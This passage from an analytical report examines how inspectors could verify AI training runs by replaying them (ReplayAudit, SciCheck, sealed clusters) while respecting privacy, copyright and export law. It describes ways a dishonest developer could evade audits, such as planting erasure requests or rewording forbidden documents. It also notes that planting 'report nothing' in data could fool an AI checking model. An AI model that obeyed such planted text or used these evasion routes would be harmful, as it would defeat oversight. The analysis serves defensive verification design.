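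The ruling is a modest precedent for inspections. Stein asked only whether Wang had made a clear error, rather than deciding the question afresh, and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Another judge could weigh the same interests differently. His point about voluntary disclosure also wouldn't apply to most training data, since someone whose name appears on a scraped web page never gave OpenAI anything. A company could answer that the page, unlike a private chat, was public.

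Under the protective order, OpenAI said, only the Times's outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired could see the conversations. OpenAI also said it had set up controls to stop them copying or printing material that was not directly relevant. An inspectorate could add the same restrictions, but it would still need de-identification, because the people allowed access could otherwise read personal details.

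### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample of 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was still pending. It had used an AI tool to remove personal details, making more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation.

At a hearing on 15 January, Wang called this "mind boggling". OpenAI, which had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", explained that it had "augmented" its usual redaction tool. She replied that the extra layers had made the data "unusable", after months of argument over whether OpenAI had to provide it at all. OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January, more than five weeks after the first. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

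Heavy redaction therefore defeated even a text search, which, unlike a replay, can tolerate many missing words. The dispute also shows the risk of letting the company under inspection decide how much to remove. The company has reasons to remove too much, some of them legitimate, and the other side finds out only on delivery. If OpenAI had first run its tool on a few thousand conversations and shown Wang the results, the problem would have come to light months earlier.

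The sample had also changed since the parties agreed on it. According to the publishers, OpenAI had deleted and replaced more than a million of the selected conversations, and replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They argue that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched news from the web to answer a question.

The publishers later learned of another collection. They say that by June 2023, before any of them had sued, OpenAI had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed the personal details. OpenAI resisted handing over this set, partly on privacy grounds, and argued that it was incomplete and unrepresentative. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the set had been available to them since April 2025, on the same virtual machine as the training data.

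The publishers think that OpenAI either forgot the conversations were on the inspection machine or hid them. Either would be bad for privacy as well as for the lawsuit, because the other side's experts could have opened tens of millions of users' conversations for a year while OpenAI was arguing that such access would invade users' privacy. The conversations had at least been stripped of personal details. But a developer that doesn't know what data is on an inspection machine can't judge whether it may lawfully show that data, and keeping track is harder with a training dataset, which is much larger and more varied than a set of chat logs.

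### The request for sanctions

In their July 2026 motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to make the company pay their costs, including their experts' time in the sandbox. They also ask the judge to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

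OpenAI replied in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to avoid having to prove their case, and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the motion mischaracterises events and objects to practices that are routine in heavily fought cases. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of Times employees' use of OpenAI's models.

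The allegations of concealed search tools and unlawful deletion remain unproven. OpenAI's chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion. The case has meanwhile moved on to the publishers' main claims. In September OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asked Stein to decide them without a trial.

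His decision on sanctions will matter to designers of inspection schemes because the publishers want him to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to OpenAI. The federal rules allow a judge to presume this about lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent. An inspectorate could adopt a harsher rule and count any segment that the developer cannot produce as a failed replay. That would remove the incentive to delete, but it would also punish developers that had deleted data because a user, a data seller or a court in a copyright case required it.

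## What hashed commitments hide and what they leave exposed

Hashed commitments could have prevented part of the dispute over OpenAI's chat logs. If the company had given the publishers a hash of its list of selected conversations when the parties agreed on the sample, the publishers could have proved any later change to the list without seeing the list in advance. In a replay scheme, the developer likewise hands over hashes during training, and the inspector sees no data until it picks a segment to check.

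Hashed commitments largely avoid the privacy, copyright and licensing problems for batches that the inspector never opens. Once the inspector challenges a batch, however, the developer has to produce the data behind the hash, and it needs the same legal permission as if it had shown that data at the start.

### Binding and hiding

A commitment should be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce different data that fits it, and hiding, so that the inspector cannot work out the data from it. The usual method hashes the data $d$ together with a salt $s$, a random number that the developer keeps secret:

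$$c = H(d \,\|\, s)$$

The developer hands over the commitment $c$. To open it, the developer reveals $d$ and $s$, and the inspector recomputes the hash and checks that it matches $c$. A developer could cheat only by finding two inputs with the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash, that takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

A developer can still commit to a false batch from the start. Xia and colleagues point out that a valid hash does not prove that anyone carried out the training step it describes, so the inspector also needs the replay.

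A long run produces too many batches to handle one hash at a time, so developers can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For a run with 100,000 steps, the developer hashes each batch to make 100,000 "leaves", hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The root is 32 bytes long and commits the developer to every batch, because changing any batch would change the root. The developer can open one leaf while keeping the other batches hidden, by revealing that batch, its salt and the 17 other hashes (544 bytes in total) needed to recompute the path to the root.

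The developer can also build a smaller tree inside each batch, with one leaf per document. After deleting one document out of 4,000, it could still prove that the other 3,999 are the ones it committed to. If it had hashed the batch as a single block, it couldn't prove anything about the remaining documents. The drawback is that a single document is much easier to guess than a whole batch.

### Why an unsalted hash can give the data away

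Anyone who has a hash can test a guess at the original data by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. Suppose a developer hashes people's nine-digit identity numbers without a salt. There are a billion possible numbers, and a fast graphics card can compute about ten billion hashes a second, so it can try them all in about a tenth of a second.

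Most training documents are much longer than an identity number, but someone who already knows most of a document has to guess only the rest. If a clinic sends all its patients the same letter, a person who knows the wording and a patient's name could try every diagnosis on a standard list almost instantly. Guessing a whole batch is far harder because the person would need to know all 4,000 documents and their order.

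A secret 256-bit salt stops this attack. Someone who guesses the document correctly would still have to guess the salt, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values. At ten billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than $10^{59}$ years.

Each leaf needs its own salt. If one salt covered the whole run, the developer would reveal it at the first challenge, and the inspector could then test guesses against every other leaf. Opening a leaf also discloses the hash of the leaf beside it, and if that leaf had no salt, the inspector could test guesses about its contents against the hash.

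### Confirming that a developer used a known work

An unsalted hash can also show that a developer trained on a particular book or article. Choi and colleagues proposed hashing each item in a dataset without a salt, joining the hashes, adding a 32-bit number chosen by the developer and hashing the result. The final hash sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the developer cannot arrange the data to suit a false account. An inspector with only the list of item hashes can repeat the calculation and check the declared order.

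The inspector could also use that list for other purposes. A publisher that obtained it, for example through a court order, could hash its own articles and look for matches. A match would require identical text, including spaces, but the publisher could download the same text if the developer had used a public web corpus. A match would be strong evidence that the article was in the declared dataset, but a failed search would prove little because the developer might have cleaned the page differently. Comparing two developers' lists would also reveal which documents they had in common.

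Rightsholders might therefore prefer unsalted hashes. Inspectors could also use them to search the dataset for exact copies of forbidden documents they already have, without reading anything else in it. With salted hashes, the developer has to run that search or let a trusted program do it.

Choi and colleagues' method could work with a separate salt for each item. The developer could then try different salts until it got a convenient data order, but it can already do much the same by editing the dataset, since changing a single comma produces a completely different order.

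### Whether a hash is personal data

European authorities generally treat hashing as a form of pseudonymisation. The EDPS's *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), a joint paper with the Spanish data protection authority, warns that hashing can leave a high risk of identification. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the risk grows with what an outsider knows about the input, for example that all the hashes came from one Spanish operator's phone numbers. The EDPS paper suggests protections such as salts and encryption, and tells companies to assess everything connected with the hashing, including any other information they keep.

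The EDPB adopted the final version of its blockchain guidelines in July 2026. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, and the EDPB (2026) notes that nobody can alter or remove a single entry without others detecting it. Inspectors would value that property, but it makes erasure difficult. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient for a public blockchain. The EDPB also treats a salted hash of personal data as personal data.

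The guidelines are more favourable to commitments that hide their contents perfectly. Every possible batch fits such a commitment when combined with the right secret number, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which batch the developer used. Once the developer deletes the data and the secret number, nobody can connect what is left to a person. However, these commitments bind the developer less strongly, because they could also be opened to show different batches, and only the difficulty of finding those openings stops the developer from cheating.

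In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined companies' requests to approve particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. It accepts advanced cryptography, if carefully tested, as an addition to other safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that salting its hashes makes them comply with the GDPR.

Whether a hash is personal data may also depend on who holds it. After EDPS v SRB, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A developer that keeps the documents and salts can connect each hash to a person, so the hash is personal data for that developer. For an inspector with only a salted hash, identifying anyone looks practically impossible. IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* explains that the EDPB also asks whether the data relates to a person. A root that covers 400 million documents hardly relates to any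 one of the people in them.

However, the inspector has a legal right to demand some of the documents. In Breyer, the Court of Justice took into account that a website operator could legally get a visitor's name through the authorities and the internet provider. By that reasoning, a hash might be personal data for an inspector that can choose which batch to open. Random selection weakens this argument, because an inspector that opens 1 per cent of the batches, and cannot choose which, is unlikely to see any particular person's data.

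The risk also changes over time. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB expects AI to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. A model with a lot of information about someone can better guess what was hashed if the hash is unsalted, but that information does not help anyone guess a random 256-bit salt. The EDPB's separate guidelines on pseudonymisation were still on its work programme in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*.

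A hash contains none of a work's text or images, so handing one over does not copy the work. But a developer in Hangzhou might need approval under China's Data Security Law to give a US agency even a list of hashes. A developer also could not safely assume that hashing patient records one by one takes them outside the US bulk-data rule, which covers anonymised data too.

### What the auditor sees in ReplayAudit

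ReplayAudit, a system Xia and colleagues published in late 2026, shows how commitments work in a complete audit. At every training step, the provider writes a short record containing a reference to the batch, a link to the previous record, and hashes of the model's state before and after the step. It also reports the prediction error and how far the weights moved. It then hashes the record with a fresh 256-bit salt. After the last step, the provider commits to the run by handing over the root of a tree built from all the record hashes.

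The auditor picks which steps to check only after acknowledging the seal. In the full design, the choice depends on a random number that a public service publishes afterwards, so neither side can control which steps are chosen. The provider then opens the checkpoint and batches for each chosen step, and the replay begins.

Each hashed commitment takes 0.079 milliseconds, about 0.002 per cent of a training step on a 7-billion-weight model. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable.

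Xia and colleagues tested the system on a 100-step run with a checkpoint every five steps. They had planted two false reports and a skipped update in the run. The auditor drew ten steps at random, and the first seven passed. The provider had reported that the weights did not change at step 35, but they did change when the auditor replayed it, so the auditor rejected the run. Training took about six minutes and the audit took about two and a half.

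Each replay starts from an earlier checkpoint, so checking one step can also require opening the batches for steps before it. If the auditor had finished checking all ten drawn steps, it would have needed the batches for 26 of the run's 100 steps.

An auditor can use the provider's reports to focus checks on unusual steps, which may reduce the number of batches that have to be opened. On a smaller model, Xia and colleagues falsified the learning rate at five of 100 steps. Sampling guided by the reports needed 12 checks for a 90 per cent chance of picking a false step, while uniform sampling needed 37. But when the provider had skipped five updates instead, guided sampling needed 46 checks, more than uniform sampling. Xia and colleagues calculated these figures knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not know. A dishonest provider could also smooth its reports to direct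 the auditor's attention elsewhere.

Xia and colleagues list what the auditor can see, which amounts to the following.

| Material | What the auditor sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings and dataset root | All of it, with no promise that the root hides the data | Before training |
| Step commitments | Hashes, which hide the records only if the salts are fresh and secret | By the time of the seal |
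| Reported errors and weight changes | Figures for every step | By the time of the seal |
| Batches | The full data for every replayed step | After the challenge |
| Checkpoints and model states | Everything the replay needs | After the challenge |

The prototype used published salts, so its commitments did not hide anything. This did no harm in the tests, which used public data, and the system is meant for clients auditing work on their own datasets. Published salts would be a serious flaw if a regulator were checking someone else's data.

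Xia and colleagues write that a hash being hard to reverse does not by itself guarantee privacy. A scheme meant to keep the data private would have to specify which commitments, reports and results become public, and prove that an auditor learns nothing more, which their system does not attempt.

### How much disclosure a commitment avoids

Commitments keep most of a run hidden. In the earlier example, each segment covers 100 steps and 400,000 documents, so the 100,000-step run has 1,000 segments. An inspector that challenges ten of them opens 4 million documents, and the other 396 million stay hidden. If the developer later destroys those documents and their salts, the inspector can never open them.

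This helps with data minimisation and limits the damage from a leak, but the developer still needs permission, because the commitment only postpones disclosure of the documents the inspector opens. The developer doesn't know in advance which segments the inspector will draw, so it must have the right to show all of them. If it mixed an archive whose licence forbids this disclosure into every batch, it will breach the licence at the first challenge.

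The postponement can still be useful because it gives the developer time to obtain a seller's consent or an export licence, and a treaty might come into force before anyone issues a challenge. But if the developer never gets permission, the inspector cannot check the hashes.

Some schemes let a developer answer a challenge without handing over the committed data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for several computers to jointly audit committed training data while keeping it secret. Other schemes use zero-knowledge proofs or open the data only on the developer's site.

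### Choosing segments while training is still under way

ReplayAudit requires the provider to keep everything until the run ends, whereas *SciCheck* selects segments to check during training. After each epoch (one pass through the dataset), the scientist who trains the model posts a single root covering that epoch's checkpoints to a shared ledger. A random value that did not exist before the posting, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments to check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the others, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments.

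SciCheck avoids disclosing training data, but only because the verifying scientist already has the dataset. The scientist who trained the model sends checkpoints and a list of index numbers showing which examples went into each batch. This works for public data or for a dataset that both sides lawfully hold. It would not help an inspector without access to a developer's licensed archives or its customers' files.

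SciCheck's timetable could still be useful to such an inspector. SciCheck deletes only checkpoints, but a developer could apply the same rule to its stored batches and discard each one as soon as the draw did not select it. The developer would then keep perhaps 1 per cent of the run for inspection instead of all of it, which would be much easier to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on storage. But an inspector who became suspicious a year later could not check the discarded batches.

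Early draws also make fraud easier. If a run gets exactly ten checks and all ten happen by the middle, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest and can fake it safely. *SciCheck* suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. Its experiments did not test this defence or use a real ledger, and they fixed the draws before each run began.

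With ten checks per run, between 31 and 49 per cent of runs that were one-tenth fabricated passed the replay test. Catching 95 per cent of such runs would take 29 checks.

### What erasure does to a sealed segment

ReplayAudit counts a missing record or batch against the provider, whatever the reason, so the auditor would reject a run even if the provider had deleted a document to comply with a right-to-erasure request.

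This would happen often. Let $p$ be the share of documents that the developer erases after training and $n$ the number of documents in a segment. If each document has the same chance of erasure, independently of the others, the probability that a segment is still complete is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the developer erases one document in 100,000, a segment of 400,000 documents loses four on average, and the probability that it loses none is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 per cent. If the developer erases one in a million, that probability is 67 per cent. In a run with 400 million documents, these rates mean erasing 4,000 and 400 documents respectively. A large developer could easily receive enough erasure requests to reach 400.

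Treating each erasure as independent is a simplification, because one person may ask the developer to delete forty pages at once, and a website's owner may ask for thousands. The estimate would still hold fairly well if the developer shuffled its documents before training, since the erased ones would be scattered through the run. If it trained on one source after another, the erasures would be concentrated in fewer segments. For example, if the 4,000 erased documents formed 100 groups of 40, each within a single segment, about 90 per cent of the segments would remain complete.

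### Earlier challenges and shorter segments

The simplest remedy is to issue the challenge sooner. If people ask the developer to erase 400 of the 400 million documents each month, 67 per cent of segments are intact after one month, 30 per cent after three and less than 1 per cent after a year. An inspector that draws segments during training, as in SciCheck, would lose very few of them to erasure. This suits a regulator that knows about a run from the start, but a treaty inspectorate that learns of the run afterwards would have much less left to check.

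Shorter segments also help because each contains fewer documents. The table assumes a model with 1.6 billion weights and checkpoints that use 12 bytes per weight, enough to store the weight and the two running averages that a common training algorithm keeps.

| Steps per segment | Documents | Intact if 1 in 100,000 erased | Intact if 1 in a million erased | Storage for all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
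| 100 | 400,000 | 1.8% | 67% | 19 terabytes |
| 10 | 40,000 | 67% | 96% | 192 terabytes |
| 5 | 20,000 | 82% | 98% | 384 terabytes |
| 1 | 4,000 | 96% | 99.6% | 1,920 terabytes |

Ten segments of ten steps expose as many documents as one segment of 100 steps, but the inspector can expect to replay six or seven of the ten segments even at the higher erasure rate. Using shorter segments would require more storage, hundreds of times more for the largest models. Drawing the segments during training and deleting the other checkpoints would avoid most of the extra storage.

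An inspector could also try to replay a segment with a gap in it. With one leaf per document, the developer can prove that the remaining documents are genuine. The developer could fill the missing document's place with neutral tokens to keep the rest of the text aligned. Exact replay would still fail, but a test with a tolerance might pass if only four documents in 400,000 were missing. The smallest change in Choi and colleagues' main experiments affected 5 per cent of a segment, so those experiments do not show how well this would work. A gap would also make it slightly easier for a dishonest developer to hide forbidden data.

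### Records of lawful deletion and how to abuse them

An inspection agreement could allow the developer to explain gaps left by erased documents. For each erased document, the developer would record its position in the hash tree, the date and the legal ground, but not the name of the person concerned. If the inspector later drew the segment at that position, the inspector would mark it as unavailable instead of failed and draw another.

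The developer would also have to delete the document's salt. Otherwise it could still hash a copy of the document and confirm that it had been in the batch, which would defeat much of the purpose of erasure. But without the salt, the developer could no longer prove what it deleted. Someone independent, such as a data protection authority, would have to see the request and the document before it is deleted, then confirm that the deletion was genuine.

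A cheating developer could abuse this arrangement in several ways. The crudest would be to wait for the challenge and then claim that it had already deleted a document it wants to hide. Requiring the developer to send the inspector a hash of its deletion record every day would prevent this, because the developer could not backdate an entry.

A developer that plans ahead is harder to stop. Before training, it could insert a web page about one of its employees into each segment it intended to falsify. Afterwards, the employee would ask for the page to be erased. The request would be genuine and the deletion lawful, but one missing page would make the whole segment impossible to replay exactly.

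The inspector could look for an unusual number of unavailable segments, but this works only if honest erasures are rare. At an erasure rate of one in a million, honest erasures would leave about 330 of the 1,000 segments incomplete, give or take 15 by chance, so ten more would not stand out. At one in 100,000, almost every segment would be incomplete and the developer would hardly need to plant anything.

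A better defence is to let the inspector act before the deletion. The developer would report each erasure request when it arrived, and the inspector could replay a random sample of the affected segments within the month that the GDPR normally allows for a response. If 400 requests a month affected about 330 segments and the inspector replayed ten of those, a developer that had planted requests in ten falsified segments would have roughly a one in four chance of being caught. Without the planted requests, an inspector who replayed ten segments drawn from the whole run would have had about a one in ten chance of catching it.

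This would use a person's data once more after they had asked for its removal. The GDPR requires a response without undue delay, so a developer could not safely keep a document for an inspector on its own initiative. The law that set up the inspections would have to authorise the final replay and set a short deadline for it.

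## Whether replaying the data in place avoids the conflicts

A hashed commitment keeps a batch secret only until the inspector challenges it. The developer could meet the challenge without showing anyone the batch if a sealed computer ran the replay and released only the result. In Shavit's design, the developer takes the data to a neutral cluster. Cankaya proposes a newer design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In this design, the data stays in the developer's building and the inspector installs a computer beside it. This difference matters legally because many of the rules on transfers, exports and licensed data apply when data moves or changes hands.

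### Taking the data to a neutral cluster

In Shavit's inspection scheme, built-in software on each training chip saves the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory at random moments and records a hash of it. An inspector reads the hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer then has to account for each hash with a hashed record of a training run, including separate hashes for the settings, the checkpoints and every item of data.

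For the replay, the inspector gives the cluster the hashes for one segment, and the developer brings the checkpoint, batches and settings that the hashes were made from. The cluster hashes these and checks that the results match the inspector's hashes. It then reruns the training steps, compares the new weights with the piece that the chip saved, and reports a pass or fail. A fail leads to an investigation. After a pass, the inspector can have the cluster check the run against the agreed rules, for example by testing a random sample of the data for forbidden material.

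The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, so that the developer can trust it with secrets. The inspector must also be able to trust its calculations. A third party could run it, or both sides could oversee it together. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply, guard and operate the computers. The developer would control everything that leaves the room, check that nobody carries out a storage device and, if necessary, enclose the cluster in metal to block radio signals.

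### Bringing the inspector's computer to the data

Cankaya assumes the hardest case, two rival states with the best hackers in the world, neither of which will trust a chip that the other has made. Devices called network taps sit on the cables of the developer's AI servers and hash the traffic that passes through. Only the hashes leave the site. The developer keeps the traffic itself and can add a list of what each stretch of it contained. When the inspector challenges some of the hashes, the audit takes five steps:

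1. The inspector sends the challenge into the audit environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the developer's facility, over a link that can carry data in only one direction.
2. The developer supplies the data behind the challenged hashes and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. At least three computers from different suppliers receive identical copies. The developer trusts one of them, the inspector another, and an outside party the third. Each computer checks the data against the hashes.
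4. Each computer repeats the calculation and screens the work for breaches of the agreed rules.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes out to both sides. It might list only the hashes that the inspector challenged, or point to the hashes of suspect data.

Glass splitters in the cables let both sides watch what enters and leaves. The audit computers might fill only three server racks, so they would be easier to guard than a whole data centre. They also need stricter protection, because the inspector's machine handles raw training data and weights, and leaking even a few bits could matter. Both designs therefore depend on blocking side channels, such as radio signals or changes in power use that carry hidden messages.

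Cankaya also considers a shared audit site outside the developer's premises, which would leave fewer places to guard. Legally, this would be the same as using a neutral cluster, since the developer would have to send the data off-site.

The draft illustrates the system with one request to a chatbot, but training is harder to tap because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a tap for the link between a data centre and the outside world. Training data crosses that link when it arrives, but the tap can't record how the training program later sorts it into batches. A replay would therefore still need the developer's own commitments to its batches and checkpoints. The tap does add a check on secret work, because the results would eventually have to leave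 through the link. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random challenges give a 96 per cent chance of finding misreporting that affects one record in 1,000.

The hashes from a tap also need protection against guessing. A chatbot that streams its answer may send each word, or part of a word, in about 200 bytes of standard packaging. If a tap hashed that message alone and without a salt, the inspector could work out the word by testing every likely one, unless the packaging contained enough random characters. Cankaya leaves open how much traffic each hash should cover.

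### What exists so far

Neither design exists as a complete system. The closest working system is the fine-tuning audit in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, which runs on real secure enclaves with open models. Large models don't fit in the enclave, so the system divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, and saves the intermediate results at the block boundaries. A block from the middle of the model can start from these saved results instead of the text, so an inspector could use the same method to check much of a calculation without loading any documents. However, the saved results are derived from the documents and may still be personal data.

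According to Cankaya, some components of the MIRI design also exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, taps its network to capture and time the traffic. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a device that strips hidden signals from traffic, though nobody has built the hardwired version that a treaty would probably need. Arms-control researchers developed CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no go". Baker and colleagues describe a British government pilot with Anthropic that used security features in AI chips to run safety tests confidentially.

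The audit environment, in which computers from three mutually suspicious parties check one another, has been designed but not built. The data-centre tap has not been built either, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Basic questions remain open, including how to install and power the inspector's computers without creating a leak.

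### How each conflict fares

If the designs worked as intended, they would change the legal position roughly as follows.

| Conflict | In-place replay | Neutral cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for using personal data | Reduces it: nobody outside receives the data, but the rerun still needs a basis | Also needs a basis for giving the data to the cluster's operator |
| Data minimisation | Largely removes it if only agreed tests run | Similar, with more risk of a leak on the way |
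| Retention and erasure | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Copyright | Reduces it: new copies stay on site | Reduces it less, because a copy travels |
| Data licences | Removes most of the disclosure problem but leaves limits on purpose and duration | Can breach bans on disclosing or moving the data |
| Promises to customers | Reduces it: no outsider reads the files, but promises about use and deletion remain | Similar, plus possible disclosure to the operator |
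| Transfers abroad | Removes it in the EU and usually in the US, while China may require approval even for the result | A transfer if the cluster is abroad or an international body runs it |
| Deemed export | Removes it, because no foreign inspector learns any technology | Removes it, but taking controlled technology across a border is an actual export |

The middle column assumes that replaying the data in place does not disclose it to a third party, but a court might disagree. One of the three audit computers belongs to the inspector or comes from a supplier the inspector trusts, and a data seller could argue that the developer discloses the batch to a third party by loading it onto that machine. The developer would answer that nobody can open the machine and that only the verdict comes out of it. The developer has the better argument while the machine stays sealed, but that argument weakens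 if the inspector later takes the machine home to look for tampering, because the batch is still on it.

An agreement should therefore say who owns the storage and require both sides to wipe it before anything leaves. Cankaya describes a way to prove that a machine is empty by filling its memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data. If every piece comes back correctly, the memory has no room for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of servers and hours for their drives. The method is still in early experiments.

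The developer needs a legal basis and an exception for sensitive data even to rerun the batch on its own premises, and sealing the room provides neither. In-place replay helps most when a private auditor relies on legitimate interests, because it affects the people in the data much less than handing the data over would.

The MIRI design may create more copies than a simple handover would, because it gives the batch to three computers. For copyright, though, whether the copies are temporary matters more than how many there are. The EU exempts some temporary copies that a machine deletes automatically, and copies in Shavit's cluster, which has no permanent storage, fit that description well. The developer could get the same benefit on site by having the audit computers hold the batch only in memory.

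Replaying the data on site makes it easier to comply with licences that restrict where the data may be held. But if a contract requires the buyer to keep the data on its own secure network, the seller might object to replaying it on an isolated machine outside that network.

### Keeping the data for the audit

Retention is the conflict that in-place replay does not resolve, and the MIRI design could make it worse. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, so that anyone cheating would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet. This is good for security, but it gives the developer a reason to keep everything for as long as possible, while data protection law requires it to delete data it no longer needs. The taps also record customers' prompts, so a data centre that has to store all its traffic for inspectors could not offer "zero data retention"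 to businesses that pay for it.

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality to include the privacy of people in the data, alongside company and state secrets. They separate what the inspector sees, which a sealed computer deals with, from how the data is stored. For storage, they suggest keeping the data for only a few days, keeping it in its owner's country, or exempting customers who own very little of it. Large customers could hold their own records and produce them on request. The inspector could also choose a random sample of the hashes, and the developer would keep only the data behind that sample.

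Drawing the sample early, like the draws during training in *SciCheck*, fits best with the law on erasure. Letting customers hold the records suits a hospital that has paid for fine-tuning, but the inspection would then depend on the hospital as well as the developer. The exemption for small owners makes sense for chatbot traffic but does little for scraped web pages, whose authors don't know anyone is storing their work. The same researchers estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it, so cost doesn't justify keeping too little or too much.

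### Rules about the content of the data

To check a ban on training with, say, code that exploits security holes, a person or a program has to find out what the documents in the batch contain, which isn't necessary for checking a cap on computing power.

Software can scan the text inside the sealed environment without any person seeing it, but the scan still counts as processing under the GDPR. A replay repeats a calculation that the developer has already performed, whereas a scan analyses each document in a new way and may produce new, sensitive information, such as a label marking somebody's forum post as extremist. The developer therefore needs to justify the scan separately, and the law or agreement behind the inspection should mention it explicitly.

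Even a short answer can reveal private data. For example, an inspector could submit a test that passes only if a particular person's medical file is in the batch. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item among a million, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Both sides should therefore approve each test before it runs and limit how many run. But a developer that knows the tests can prepare for them, for example by rewording forbidden documents until the scanner misses them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the tests hidden from the developer and using an agreed program to restrict what inspectors can test for and how much the results can reveal.

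Scanners make mistakes, and a training segment is large enough for small error rates to matter. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. A segment of 400,000 documents would then produce 400 false alarms. If four documents were forbidden and the scanner found them all, about 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A person or a second, more careful program would have to read the flagged documents.

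That program could be an AI model. Cankaya points to Agentic Witnessing, a system in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A developer could try to fool the model by planting a sentence such as "report nothing" in a training document, and the system's designers acknowledge the danger of such attacks. An AI model could probably cut 400 alarms to a handful, but a person will need to look at the evidence for any serious accusation against a state or company.

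### When a check fails

Shavit writes that a failed replay prompts an investigation, and Cankaya leaves the conduct of investigations out of scope. In-place replay is most likely to fail to keep the data private during such an investigation.

The MIRI design distinguishes several kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the developer fails outright. If the calculation gives a different answer, the developer may have lied, or a setting or a chip may have been faulty. If the three audit computers disagree, no result comes out. One of them might have been rigged to fail, because even a fault sends the inspector one bit of information. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

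To explain an arithmetical mismatch, investigators would first want the software versions, the chip settings and the logs, and they usually wouldn't need to read the documents. If the developer committed to the model's state at every step, as in ReplayAudit, the audit computers could find the first step that went wrong. Investigators would then have at most that step's 4,000 documents to read, instead of the segment's 400,000. At a minute each, one person could read them in less than two working weeks.

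Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses. The inspector first asks for an explanation, then runs more tests on the suspect part of the run, then lets the tests reveal more than a pass or a fail. People get involved only after these steps, starting with the developer's own employees and ending with the inspector if nothing else works.

Which conflicts arise depends on who reads the data. The developer's employees can usually read it without any new disclosure, though they may be loyal to their employer. A domestic official could read it without a transfer abroad or a deemed export, but the other state would have to accept that official's word. If a foreign inspector reads it, nearly every restriction that the sealed room avoided applies again, including the need for export licences and the sellers' consent.

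The law or treaty would therefore have to set the terms for reading plaintext before the first replay. Otherwise a dishonest developer could hide its falsified steps in a segment full of hospital letters and use privacy law to block the investigation. The permission could be narrow, allowing a named official to read only the documents the tests flagged, only in the developer's building, and to take away only a written finding.

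### Proofs that need no trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof would let the inspector confirm a calculation without trusting any computer in the developer's building. The developer rewrites a training step as a very large system of equations in which the data, the weights and all intermediate results are hidden values. It then produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy the equations and match its commitments.

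Most of the work in training consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the answer is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by the researchers behind ReplayAudit, explain how a proof handles such sums. The developer claims that

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} g(x) = v$$

where the sum has $2^n$ terms. In each of $n$ rounds, the inspector sends a random number and the developer answers with a simple polynomial. Every round halves the problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a developer that has lied about the total will almost certainly get caught.

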